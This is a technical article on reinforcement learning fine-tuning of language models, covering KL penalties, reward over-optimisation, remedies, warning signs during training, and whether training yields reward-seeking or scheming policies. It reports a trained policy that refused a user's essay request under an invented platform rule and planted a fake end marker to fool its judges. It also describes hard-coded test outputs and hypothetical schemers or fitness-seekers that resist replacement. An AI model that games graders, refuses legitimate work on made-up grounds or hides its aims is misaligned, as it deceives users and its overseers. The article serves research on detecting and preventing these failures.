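In an ideal case, training on the policy's own samples favours a policy near the starting point. Suppose each update multiplies a response's probability by a factor that depends only on its score, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Repeated updates remove wrong answers and keep the correct ones in their original proportions to each other. After $n$ updates with factor $e^{\alpha r}$, the result is the target distribution for β = 1/(αn), without an added penalty. Imitating answers from elsewhere lacks this tendency because it moves the policy towards those answers however far away they are.

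Ordinary gradient steps don't follow this path exactly. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* analyses a policy with a separate logit for each outcome and no KL penalty. The ratio between the probabilities of outcomes $i$ and $j$ then changes as follows:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i\,a_i - p_j\,a_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the outcome's reward minus the current average. If two outcomes have equal, above-average rewards, the more common one gains probability faster, which widens the gap between their probabilities.

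Suppose two correct answers start with probabilities of 30% and 20%, and wrong answers make up the rest. According to the equation, the split between the correct answers goes from 60–40 to about 83–17 by the time the wrong answers have fallen to 1%. In the target distribution, the split would still be 60–40 for any positive β.

The paper goes too far in presenting this collapse as unavoidable for any algorithm that maximises average reward. The multiplicative update above maximises the same objective and leaves the split unchanged. The feedback comes from taking gradient steps on the logits. The equation also has no KL term, so it doesn't show that the drift persists through long training with an adequate KL penalty.

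The effect can still be severe in practice. In one of the paper's tests, an agent moved through a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions. The policy trained with GRPO ended up reaching only one of them, despite an entropy bonus. Dividing each reward by how often its outcome occurred led the policy to cover all four.

### A trained policy whose target is known

A very small problem allows a direct comparison between a trained policy and its target. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, uses sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, so 9 of the 27 sequences are correct. The reference policy generates a correct sequence about 35% of the time.

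As β approaches zero, the target distribution approaches the filtered model, which is the reference policy restricted to correct sequences. The trained policy can't represent this model because its probabilities for the third token depend only on the second token. Dymetman calculated every gradient exactly, so sampling noise and faulty KL estimates did not affect the results.

| β | Entropy | Most likely sequences |
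|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 at 37%, the rest spread over about 19 sequences |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 at 63%, 111 at 20%, 222 at 14% |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 at 97% |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 at 99.6% |

The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0. At small β, the trained policy would have to shift about 67% of its probability between sequences to match the filtered model. The closest policy Dymetman found of the same restricted kind would have to shift only 37%.

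Dymetman attributes the collapse to a small β combined with a policy that can't represent its target. A small β makes correctness matter far more than closeness to the reference, and the easiest way for a restricted policy to become correct is to memorise a few sequences. When Dymetman instead fitted a restricted policy to cover the filtered model's sequences, it kept more variety but was correct only about 39% of the time.

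This explanation accounts for only part of the collapse. The restricted policy could produce 000, 111 and 222 in the reference policy's proportions by copying each token after the first from the one before. Such a policy would always be correct and would be closer to the reference policy than one that only writes 000, so it has a higher objective value at every positive β. Gradient ascent must therefore have settled on a worse solution or stopped too early.

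The difference in objective value is easy to miss. If the reference policy gives 000 half of the total probability it assigns to those three sequences, the more varied policy's objective value is higher by $\beta \ln 2$, which is 0.07 at β = 0.1 and 0.007 at β = 0.01. So a policy with near-perfect accuracy and an objective value close to the maximum may still be far from the target.

Language models are much more flexible than this toy policy, so we can learn little about them from the size of the gap. But Dymetman notes that even simple rules can produce targets that no standard language model represents exactly, so the problem isn't confined to toy examples.

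### Measurements that reveal a mismatch

The best first check is to run the actual training code on a problem with a known optimum. Ziegler and colleagues made a similar check when they compared PPO with the best attainable score at each KL divergence. A problem with two possible answers is enough to find most errors in the penalty.

Suppose the reference policy gives answer A a probability of 1%, and A scores 1 while B scores 0. With β = 0.2, very large groups and enough training, the implementations should produce clearly different policies.

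| Implementation | Final probability of A |
|---|---|
| K1 in the reward, no division by standard deviation (the correct target) | 60% |
| K3 in the loss, no division by standard deviation | 80% |
| K3 in the loss, with GRPO's division | 96% |
| K1 in the loss, or K3 in the reward, no division by standard deviation | Approaches 100% |

A test with a reference probability of 50% and β = 1 would be much less useful, because training would end at nearly the same probability with K1 in the reward (73%) as with K3 in the loss (71%). Developers should choose a case where the target is far from the reference policy.

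In a full run, practitioners should also measure the KL divergence separately from the loss, by sampling new responses from the current policy, computing the log-ratio for each whole response, and averaging the results. Old rollouts aren't suitable because they came from an earlier version of the policy. If raising β doesn't reduce the measured divergence, the penalty probably isn't constraining the policy, as happens when K1 is used in the loss.

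With rewards of 0 or 1, developers can go further and calculate how much divergence a given success rate requires. If the reference policy succeeds with probability $p_0$ and the trained policy with probability $p$, Dymetman's formula for the smallest possible divergence is

$$p\ln\frac{p}{p_0} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}$$

Raising the success rate on a prompt from 50% to 90% requires a divergence of at least 0.37 nats, and reaching 100% requires only 0.69. If the measured divergence is 1.5 nats at 90% success, the policy has moved 1.13 nats further than its accuracy requires. It may have dropped some correct methods or changed its style. The excess doesn't prove that the code is faulty, since a policy that shares parameters across prompts may not be able to reach the minimum on all of them.

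The same approach gives the target distribution's success rate. A 90% rate requires a β of about 0.23 if the reference policy succeeds 10% of the time, and about 0.45 if it succeeds 50% of the time. If the trained policy's success rate is well below the predicted rate, the policy hasn't finished learning or can't sample enough correct answers. If it is well above, the penalty is probably weaker than intended.

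Developers should record entropy and the spread of raw rewards for each prompt, because averages can hide opposite problems. If all the scores on a prompt are equal and low, the policy may never have found a good answer. If they are equal and high, the policy may have learned the task or settled on one answer among several. Entropy helps distinguish these two cases, and reading a few dozen samples shows whether the policy still uses more than one method. On prompts with a small but non-zero spread, GRPO turns slight reward differences into advantages as large as those from big differences, so developers should check whether scoring the responses again ranks them in the same order.

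## Detecting when a higher score no longer means better answers

An algorithm can follow the written objective exactly and still produce worse answers, because the objective contains a proxy for the intended reward. Training logs usually record only the proxy, which can keep rising after the answers start to get worse. To find out when the proxy stops tracking the intended reward, researchers build experiments in which they can measure both.

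### A test in which a model plays the true judge

Later work has followed the experimental design of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Asking people to judge responses throughout training is expensive, so the researchers treated the scores from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They used this model to label comparisons, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then trained policies against the smaller models. Because the large model could score any response at any time, they could track both the true reward and the smaller model's reward throughout a run.

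The true judge's score rose at first, peaked and then fell, while the proxy reward kept climbing. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the true judge's score well:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

$R$ is the gain over the starting policy, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at $\ln d = a/b - 1$ and returns to zero at $\ln d = a/b$. With illustrative values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, it looks like this:

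| KL from reference (nats) | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 148 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in true score | 1.00 | 1.52 | 1.71 | 1.79 | 1.66 | 1.11 | 0 |

The peak is broad enough that the policy keeps at least 92% of the maximum gain anywhere between 10 and 40 nats, so a developer who checks only occasionally can still stop at a good point. But the peak's position is very sensitive to the constants. If $b$ were 0.3 instead of 0.4, the peak would move from 20 nats to 106. Larger proxy reward models had smaller values of $b$ in these experiments, so a KL limit that suits one reward model may be far too tight or too loose for another.

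Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. A penalty let policies reach a higher proxy reward at a given divergence, but the true judge's score at that divergence didn't measurably improve. The penalty therefore worked much like early stopping, since it changed how far a run went along the curve of true score against divergence without changing the curve. They cautioned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings. The experiment also leaves out errors caused by human labellers' biases, because the true judge was a model.

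DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it can still over-optimise. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that quality rises and falls in a similar way under DPO and related methods, often starting to drop before training has gone through the dataset once.

### How much reward a given divergence can buy

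The target distribution's formula gives a limit on how far the proxy reward can rise. No policy's objective value can exceed $\beta\log Z$, so for every positive β,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \mu \;\le\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL} + \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\big[e^{(r-\mu)/\beta}\big]$$

where $\mu$ is the reference policy's average score. If the reference policy's scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the last term equals $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$. Choosing the β that makes the right-hand side smallest gives

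$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \mu \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

Moving 2 nats from the reference policy can therefore raise the average score by at most 2 standard deviations, and moving 8 nats by at most 4. For normally distributed scores, the target distribution reaches this limit at every β. This may be why the reward in Anthropic's early experiments rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, although real runs don't reach the exact optimum.

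The limit depends on the tail of the score distribution, meaning how quickly very high scores become rare. In a light-tailed distribution, the probability of a score above $t$ shrinks at least exponentially as $t$ grows. The square-root limit holds if the tail is no heavier than a normal distribution's. With an exponential tail, which is somewhat heavier, the possible gain is still finite at any given KL divergence, but it grows almost in proportion to the divergence once the divergence is large.

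A score distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme scores become rare more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that, with such a distribution, some policy can reach any average score, however high, at any KL divergence above zero, however small.

Suppose the reference policy produces a score above $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, for $t$ of at least 1. It scores above 10,000 once in a hundred million responses. A new policy gives such responses a total probability of 0.01 and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. The new policy's average score is at least 100 higher from these responses alone. The actual gain is about 200, because scores above 10,000 average 20,000. The divergence is

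$$0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{10^{-8}} + 0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{1-10^{-8}} \approx 0.138 - 0.010 = 0.128 \text{ nats}$$

Giving a probability of 0.001 to scores above a million does even better, with a gain of about 2,000 and a divergence of only 0.02 nats. Raising β can't fix this, because the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ under a heavy-tailed reference distribution is infinite at every β. The objective then has no maximum, and the target distribution doesn't exist.

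If the extreme scores are errors, the intended reward barely changes while the proxy reward rises sharply. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They suspect that using a controller to hold the KL divergence at a fixed value could make matters worse. The policy could still raise its score by making rare exploits more extreme, and offset the extra divergence by letting its other responses get worse. They support this with an informal model, not a proof.

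Such policies exist by the theorem, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues describe them as one family among many high-scoring policies and say that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. A response that the reference policy gives once in a hundred million samples is unlikely to appear in a training run of a few hundred thousand samples, unless training first makes it more common by rewarding similar responses.

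### Why light tails aren't enough

Kwa and colleagues also prove that the best policy's intended reward grows without limit as β falls if the intended reward has no upper limit, the error is independent of it, and both have light tails. For example, if the intended reward and the error are normally distributed with equal variances under the reference policy, half of every point gained in the proxy reward is a real gain, so optimising harder always increases the intended reward.

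This doesn't match what Gao and colleagues observed, since the true judge's score eventually fell. Kwa and colleagues think the mismatch arises because errors aren't independent of quality. The same feature that makes a response bad may also inflate its score. The exploit in the earlier four-response example is such a response, and it received most of the probability at a low β even though four fixed scores can't have a heavy tail.

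Even errors that average zero at every level of quality can be harmful. In one of the paper's examples, the intended reward follows a standard normal distribution. Responses with an intended reward between −1 and 1 have normally distributed errors with variance 4, and all others have no error. If we keep only responses with extremely high proxy scores, nearly all of them come from the mediocre group, because large errors are more common than truly exceptional answers. The average intended reward then approaches 1, however strict the selection. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the formula implies 1, and either way the gain stops.)

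Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, produce heavy-tailed scores. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and another 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model with the larger one, Starling. The smaller model's scores on random text looked roughly normal, as did Starling's on the chat model's text. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

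Sampling rarely reaches the most extreme scores, so the experiments also included a direct search for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. Even at β = 0.02, the penalty would be 0.27, far more than the gain. The search covered a tiny part of more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences, so a more damaging one could exist.

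These tests measured scores rather than errors and covered only two older models. Still, they suggest that a KL penalty can outweigh the score a policy gains by producing meaningless strings. A larger concern is ordinary-looking responses that the grader overrates and the policy can easily produce.

### What happened when researchers raised the penalty

A judge that gives scores from 0 to 9 can't produce a heavy tail, so it is a good test of whether bounded scores are safe. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, updated the design of Gao and colleagues with current models. The true judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. The team used its scores on about 164,000 responses to train smaller judges, based on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They then used GRPO to train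 three policies, of 4 to 8 billion parameters, for up to 1,200 steps and compared the smaller judges' scores with the true judge's on 1,000 held-out prompts.

Most policies trained with judges that scored without reasoning eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their training judge. The true judge's score rose early and then collapsed. Larger training judges delayed the collapse and generally raised the peak, but none prevented the collapse.

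Liu and colleagues tested the KL penalty with the 14-billion-parameter judge and an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, using penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The policy exploited the judge in a similar way at every weight. The test covered only one judge and one policy, and the result may partly reflect how GRPO works. If the team used GRPO's usual penalty, K3 in the loss, the push against an overrated response could never exceed the penalty weight, β. A heavier penalty, or one with the correct gradient, might have helped more.

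*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports better results for the penalty. In the comparison described earlier, the penalty prevented a collapse when the larger mathematics policy trained against a judge model, and it raised win rates in the chat runs. The researchers stopped each chat run early based on its win rate on training prompts, so the penalty improved those runs beyond what early stopping alone achieved.

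The evidence is easier to reconcile if we think of the KL penalty as slowing all movement away from the reference policy, whether that movement improves the answers or exploits the grader. The penalty can prevent severe failure in a run that would otherwise move much too far, but it doesn't make the proxy reward more accurate. A developer can't tell from the coefficient β alone whether the penalty is strong enough, because that also depends on the reward's scale, the algorithm and how easily the policy learns to exploit the grader's mistakes.

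### When the true judge is fooled as well

Judges that reasoned before scoring seemed to solve the problem in Liu and colleagues' experiments. These judges had 4 or 8 billion parameters and learned to imitate the true judge's written reasoning. Policies trained with them scored well with both the training judge and the true judge. The table compares the judges' agreement with the true judge on held-out responses, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement.

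| Training judge | Agreement | Score from training judge | Score from true judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, no reasoning | 87.8 | Very high | Collapsed |
| 14 billion, no reasoning, given the true judge's criteria | 89.7 | Very high | Collapsed |
| 8 billion, own reasoning | 86.0 | Very high | Collapsed |
| 4 billion, imitates the true judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Very high | High |
| 8 billion, imitates the true judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Very high | High |

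Agreement on held-out responses didn't predict how well the trained policies would score with the true judge. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had the lowest agreement in the table, yet the policies trained against it scored well.

The team then read the responses and found that the Llama policy was fooling both judges. Asked for a 350-word essay about habits for success, it refused and claimed that a platform policy forbade writing essays. It then printed a marker suggesting that the response had ended, followed by praise for the refusal and an invented policy banning exactly what the user had asked for. The researchers found the same strategy consistently in more than 100 responses. Rewriting the true judge's instructions to warn against this trick didn't stop it from working.

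The trick also worked on a public benchmark. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares each response with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash, this small policy scored 89.6%, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. A policy trained with a judge that compared pairs of responses also used adversarial text to score 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult prompts.

A plausible explanation is that the smaller judges learned the true judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning. A policy trained to exploit those weaknesses in a smaller judge would also exploit them in the true judge. Judges that learned to reason without imitating the true judge led to ordinary over-optimisation, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. GPT-4.1's failure suggests that several models share some of these weaknesses.

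These results also show that Gao and colleagues' design detects over-optimisation only while the judge used as ground truth remains reliable on the policy's outputs. If a policy can fool that judge, the experiment wrongly records success.

### Wrong answers that a rule accepts

A rule that checks answers can also have exploitable errors. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied such errors in a model small enough that they could calculate every probability exactly. The model, a transformer with about 102,000 parameters, answered 64 single-digit multiplication problems by choosing among 100 two-digit strings. For each problem, the rule accepted the right answer and one wrong string. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong string while keeping the number of errors constant.

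The hack fraction is the probability that an accepted answer is wrong, averaged over the problems. The target distribution leaves this fraction unchanged at every β because accepted answers all earn the same reward. Before reinforcement learning, the measured fraction was about 0.13.

When each problem had its own wrong string, training reduced the fraction to 0.025. When all 64 problems shared one, the fraction rose to 0.160 on average, but this rise was within the noise, and half of the ten runs finished below the starting value. The difference was much clearer with GRPO, where the fraction fell by about 0.10 when the strings were all different and rose by 0.66 when they were the same. Suppression and amplification therefore occurred under different conditions, not as two stages of one run.

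A simple calculation shows why. Suppose the rule accepts a shared wrong string on a fraction $u$ of problems, and the policy passes the rule's check with probability $V$ on every problem. The string's advantage is $1 - V$ where the rule accepts it and $-V$ where the rule rejects it. If the policy is equally likely to give the string everywhere and all problems affect the same parameters equally, the average push is

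$$u(1-V) - (1-u)V = u - V$$

At a pass rate of 60%, a string that the rule accepts on 25% of problems becomes less likely, and one that it accepts on 90% becomes more likely. As the policy improves, $V$ rises, so a wrong answer that became more likely early in training may become less likely later. The real model doesn't closely meet these assumptions, and other effects of sharing parameters were about as large as this one. When Li and colleagues gave every problem its own copy of the model, the number of problems sharing a string no longer mattered.

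A KL penalty reduced accuracy in one of these tests, where each problem had a different wrong string. Without the penalty, training lowered the hack fraction by itself. Raising β from 0 to 0.3 returned the hack fraction to its starting value and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. Because the penalty kept wrong answers at their original share of accepted answers, accuracy couldn't have exceeded about 87% even if the policy had passed every check.

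The next experiment compared two repairs to a rule that accepted both kinds of wrong string. Each repair removed the same number of errors. Accuracy after training was 98.7% when the rule stopped accepting the string shared by every problem, and 90.9% when it stopped accepting the 64 separate strings. Tripling the learning rate widened the gap to 38 percentage points. The rule's reward was at least 0.973 in all these runs, so it did not reveal the difference in accuracy.

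The experiment is tiny, and the researchers planted the wrong answers through supervised training. In a language model, an error shared across prompts would more likely be a method, such as special-casing the visible tests, than an identical string. Even if the numbers don't transfer, it is sensible for teams auditing a rule to look first for mistakes that the rule accepts and the model already makes across many prompts.

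### Remedies and what they assume

Each remedy relies on something being true about the grader's errors. If that assumption fails, more of the same remedy won't help much.

| Remedy | Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score from several reward models | The models make different mistakes | All of them learned the same bias |
| Chi-squared penalty | Exploits are rare under the reference policy | The reference policy already gives overrated responses often |
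| Robust reward | The intended reward is among the plausible ones considered | The set is too narrow, or so wide that no change looks safe |
| Bounded reward | Differences between very high scores don't matter | Rare, extreme outcomes matter, or a bad response reaches the cap |
| Gradient penalty | Overrated responses form narrow peaks | The grader overrates a broad class of responses |
| Stopping by an independent judge | The second judge makes different mistakes | The policy fools both judges |

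An ensemble is a group of reward models trained on different samples of the comparisons or from different starting points. Suppose four of them score a good response between 1.4 and 1.6, and give an exploit scores of 5, 1, 1 and 1. The exploit has the higher average, 2 against about 1.5, but the lower minimum. Using the minimum as the reward therefore protects against a mistake that at least one model avoids. Developers must first make the scores comparable, because each reward model's zero point is arbitrary. They can do this by, for instance, subtracting each model's average score over the reference policy's responses to the same prompt. An ensemble cannot correct a preference for flattery that all the labellers share.

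The chi-squared penalty replaces the KL divergence with

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - 1$$

This charges far more for making a rare response common. In the heavy-tailed example, the policy that gained about 200 points for 0.13 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about 10,000. For any error $e(y)$, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality also gives

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_\pi[e] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e]\big| \le \sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\,\operatorname{Var}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(e)}$$

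If the error has finite variance under the reference policy, limiting the divergence limits how much of that error the policy can exploit. A tail probability that falls as $1/t^2$ just fails this condition, while one that falls as $1/t^3$ meets it. However, the penalty is as large for a rare but excellent solution as for a rare exploit. It is also harder to estimate from samples, because a few very large probability ratios can dominate the average.

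A robust method considers every reward function that fits the comparisons reasonably well and chooses the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over the reference policy across those functions. If the data don't show whether people would like a new kind of response, at least one plausible reward function will give it a low score, so the method avoids it. The worst-case improvement is guaranteed only for the reward functions considered. Since staying at the reference policy always gives an improvement of zero, a very cautious developer may end up with a policy that barely differs from it.

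Kwa and colleagues point out that bounding the reward removes catastrophic Goodhart but can introduce a new error. In their example of a stock-trading agent, financial returns really are heavy-tailed, and a capped reward would give the agent no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. A cap is easier to justify for chat responses, though the 0–9 judges show that it gives little protection when a bad response can earn a 9.

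The gradient penalty takes a different approach from penalties on divergence. It maximises roughly

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \nu\,\|\nabla_\theta J\|^2$$

where $\nu$ sets its weight and $J$ is the average proxy reward. If a slight change in the policy would change its reward sharply, this term pushes training towards a flatter region. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that the intended reward rarely jumps between two nearly identical responses, so a proxy that does jump is probably wrong about one of them. The proof assumes responses that vary continuously, which text doesn't, so the case for using this penalty on language models is mainly experimental.

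That case is fairly good for small models, since the gradient penalty beat the KL penalty throughout the earlier comparison. When the researchers repeated the whole process with three different reward models, the gradient penalty's advantage was largest with a weak reward model, while resetting the reference policy did slightly better with the most accurate one. The extra computation was modest. In one setting, a policy update went from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds. The researchers warn that the method could encourage reward hacking if the grader overrates a broad, flat region. A judge that consistently rewards length or flattery might do this.

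To decide when to stop training, the developer can score saved versions of the policy with a judge that training never uses, and keep the version that scores highest. This needs no change to the training algorithm. Because the peak in the judge's score is usually broad, a check every few nats should be enough if the curve resembles the one Gao and colleagues found. The judge should differ from the training grader in its data and model family, not just its instructions. People still need to read some of the responses, because both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 gave high scores to text that a human reader would reject at once. The final evaluation should use a separate set of judgments, because choosing the best of many saved versions favours those that the stopping judge happens to overrate.

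New human comparisons of the current policy's responses can correct the proxy score itself, as they did in the 2017 robot experiments, whereas the other methods mostly limit the damage from a wrong score. The comparisons are expensive, and they help only if the evaluators can recognise the fault.

### Signs of trouble during a run

The most direct sign is that the training score rises while the score from independent evaluators stays flat or falls. Developers should plot both scores against the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy as well as against training steps, because runs with different settings move away from that policy at different speeds. A training score close to its maximum also deserves a closer look, because it means that either the grader can no longer distinguish better responses from worse ones or the policy has found a response the grader always accepts.

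A sudden improvement in scores deserves as much suspicion as a decline. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with reasoning judges, the scores given by the true judge rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply. The researchers took this as a sign that the policies had found an effective strategy, and identified it by reading the responses. Developers can sample responses from just before and just after any jump and ask people to compare them without seeing the scores.

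The square-root limit provides another check. If the reference policy's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a policy that has moved 5 nats from it can gain at most 3.2. A gain of 6 would mean that the scores have a heavier tail or that the code computes the divergence incorrectly. Developers should also compare the mean score with the median. In the heavy-tailed example, the mean rises by about 200 while the median moves only from 1.41 to 1.42, so nearly all the gain comes from a few responses, which developers should read first.

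A rise in the size of the policy gradient can be a sign of reward hacking, and measuring it requires no extra judgments. In the mathematics runs with a judge model and no penalty, the gradient grew as the policy began to exploit the judge by adding stray brackets and invented HTML tags. A rise doesn't prove hacking, because the gradient also spikes harmlessly after each reset of the reference policy, while learning is fast. A small gradient doesn't rule out hacking either, since the policy may have settled in a broad region where the grader's scores are too high.

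Averages can also hide a decline on part of the task. In a run on competition mathematics with a rule-based reward and no penalty, accuracy on the easiest questions rose from 87.0% to 87.9% between steps 250 and 1,000, but accuracy on the hardest fell from 15.2% to 14.3%. With the gradient penalty, accuracy improved on both groups. These differences are small, but tracking easy and hard prompts separately takes little extra work. Tracking each reward term separately is useful for the same reason. In another run, the policy kept improving its format score at the expense of correct answers, which the total reward alone would not have shown.

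## Testing what the trained policy is pursuing

Suppose the grader makes no exploitable mistakes on the training tasks, and the policy's answers there are as good as their scores suggest. We still can't be sure how the policy will behave where the grader is wrong or absent, because quite different dispositions can produce the same answers.

A coding agent might be rewarded for the share of tests its program passes plus a reward model's score for its final message. Three kinds of agent could get a high reward: one that tries to do what the user asked, one that works out what the tests and the reward model check and aims for that, and one that has only picked up habits that raised its reward in training, such as handling empty inputs and ending with a tidy summary. The table gives the behaviour we'd expect from an idealised version of each.

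| Situation | Follows the user's intention | Seeks reward | Follows habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests are right | Correct program | Correct program | Correct program |
| One test demands a wrong result | Correct program, with a note about the test | Program that passes the test | Depends on which habit the task triggers |
| The agent learns that the grader likes short programs and the user doesn't | No change | Shorter programs | No change |
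| The agent expects no grading | Correct program | Hard to predict | Same habits as before |

Training data that contain only the first situation can't separate the three.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

Some alignment researchers argue that reinforcement learning does not generally tend to make reward a policy's goal, because a policy-gradient step strengthens whatever computation produced the rewarded tokens. If the coding agent was tracing the cause of a bug when it wrote a successful fix, training strengthens bug-tracing. It strengthens reasoning about reward only if the agent was already doing that and it helped.

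On this view, the fact that training selects policies for high reward doesn't show that the trained policy is pursuing reward. If the agent earns reward exactly when it fixes the bug, training selects just as strongly for fixing bugs, and for anything else that reliably accompanies reward. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but few people make that their main aim.

This argument is weaker for language models than for a robot trained from scratch. A language model's pretraining text already covers rewards, graders and hidden tests, so its first rollouts may include guesses about what a hidden test checks. Training will strengthen such guessing whenever it raises the score. Even a simple update rule, such as a policy-gradient method, can produce a network that makes its own plans, and nothing in the method prevents those plans from aiming at reward.

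Reward hacking, which the previous section traced through training runs, is weaker evidence of what a policy is pursuing than it seems. An agent that hard-codes the expected outputs has found an unintended way to pass the tests, but it may have no aim beyond passing them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that always adds an instruction to skip difficult tests. That could be a narrow habit. The paper calls a policy reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents its grader and its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour. The grader can be a reward model in training, a scoring program in an evaluation or a monitor in deployment. Here, a model "believes" a claim if it answers and acts as though the claim were true.

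### Which motivations training selects

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* builds on a different starting point, the behavioural selection model. Redwood is a non-profit that studies the risks of misaligned AI. The model treats training as a causal chain in which a pattern of cognition leads to actions, the actions lead to reward, and reward determines which patterns still influence behaviour in deployment. It then asks which patterns would do best at keeping themselves in place. There are three main answers:

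- Fitness-seekers aim at being selected, or at something just before it in the chain, such as reward.
- Schemers have some long-term goal and seek selection because influence in deployment would help them achieve it.
- Kludges are bundles of narrower aims, such as passing visible tests and pleasing the user, that together happen to score well in training.

Ideal versions of all three behave almost identically in training, so the reward can't determine which one a developer gets. The outcome depends on what Redwood calls implicit priors, the factors other than reward that make a network more likely to end up with one pattern than another.

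We can see roughly how priors and reward interact by applying the target distribution to dispositions as though they were responses. Under this analogy, training that rewards two dispositions equally leaves their starting odds unchanged. But suppose reward-seeking starts at 1,000 to 1 against and gets 0.01 more reward on average because it also exploits the grader's mistakes. At β = 0.001, the odds are multiplied by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and end at 22 to 1 in favour. At β = 0.02, the multiplier is only 1.65. A real network doesn't draw a disposition at random before each response, so these numbers are only illustrative.

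Redwood suggests two considerations about the priors. First, training might favor a single aim that applies in every context over a kludge, because it reinforces that aim on every task. Second, a schemer has to reason that reward is worth seeking only because it serves some other goal. This extra step makes a difference only when seeking reward wouldn't serve that goal, which never happens in training, so the step might disappear and leave a plain fitness-seeker.

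Both considerations are guesses about how networks learn, which is the main weakness of the approach. Nobody can yet measure which aims are simple for a network. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning also give the model a helpful character before reinforcement learning begins, which could be a strong prior in favour of the intended goal. If priors mostly determine the model's motivations, the selection argument shows which motivations are possible but gives little evidence about which are likely. Redwood itself calls it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise.

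Another objection is that selection during training may not finally determine an AI's aims. A capable AI could reason about its aims and revise them, and copies that share memories or messages could influence each other long after training ends. Proponents of the selection model accept that it leaves out such reflection, and that reflection could matter more than selection.

The type of fitness-seeker also affects how easily a test could catch it. A policy that wants reward on the current episode should take any safe chance to raise its score. One that wants to remain in use would give up reward now to avoid being replaced, so it would be much harder to catch.

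### Giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs

The third row of the opening table suggests an experiment in which researchers change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published such an experiment in July 2026.

Putting the grader's preference in the prompt isn't enough, because a capable model may disbelieve an odd claim or recognise it as a test. In one transcript, a model concluded that it should side with users because graders would reward that choice.

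So they used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on invented articles, memos and papers written as though some claim were true. Their early attempts taught a model about one party's preference at a time, and failed for an instructive reason. They had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then gave it documents in which EU law preferred a certain coding style. The model reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style. A model that serves users could similarly infer that users want whatever the grader rewards. The published method therefore sets two parties against each other:

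1. The researchers describe a world in which the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users prefer ordinary loops. A second description swaps the preferences.
2. A language model expands each party's preference into about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens. The documents describe what the party rewards or prefers and never show a model acting on it.
3. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the model on each world.
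4. Both copies do the same coding tasks, and a program counts how often each uses comprehensions.

Write $G_f$ for a world where the grader prefers feature $f$, and $D_{\neg f}$ for one where the opposing party prefers the alternative. The grader gap is

$$\text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

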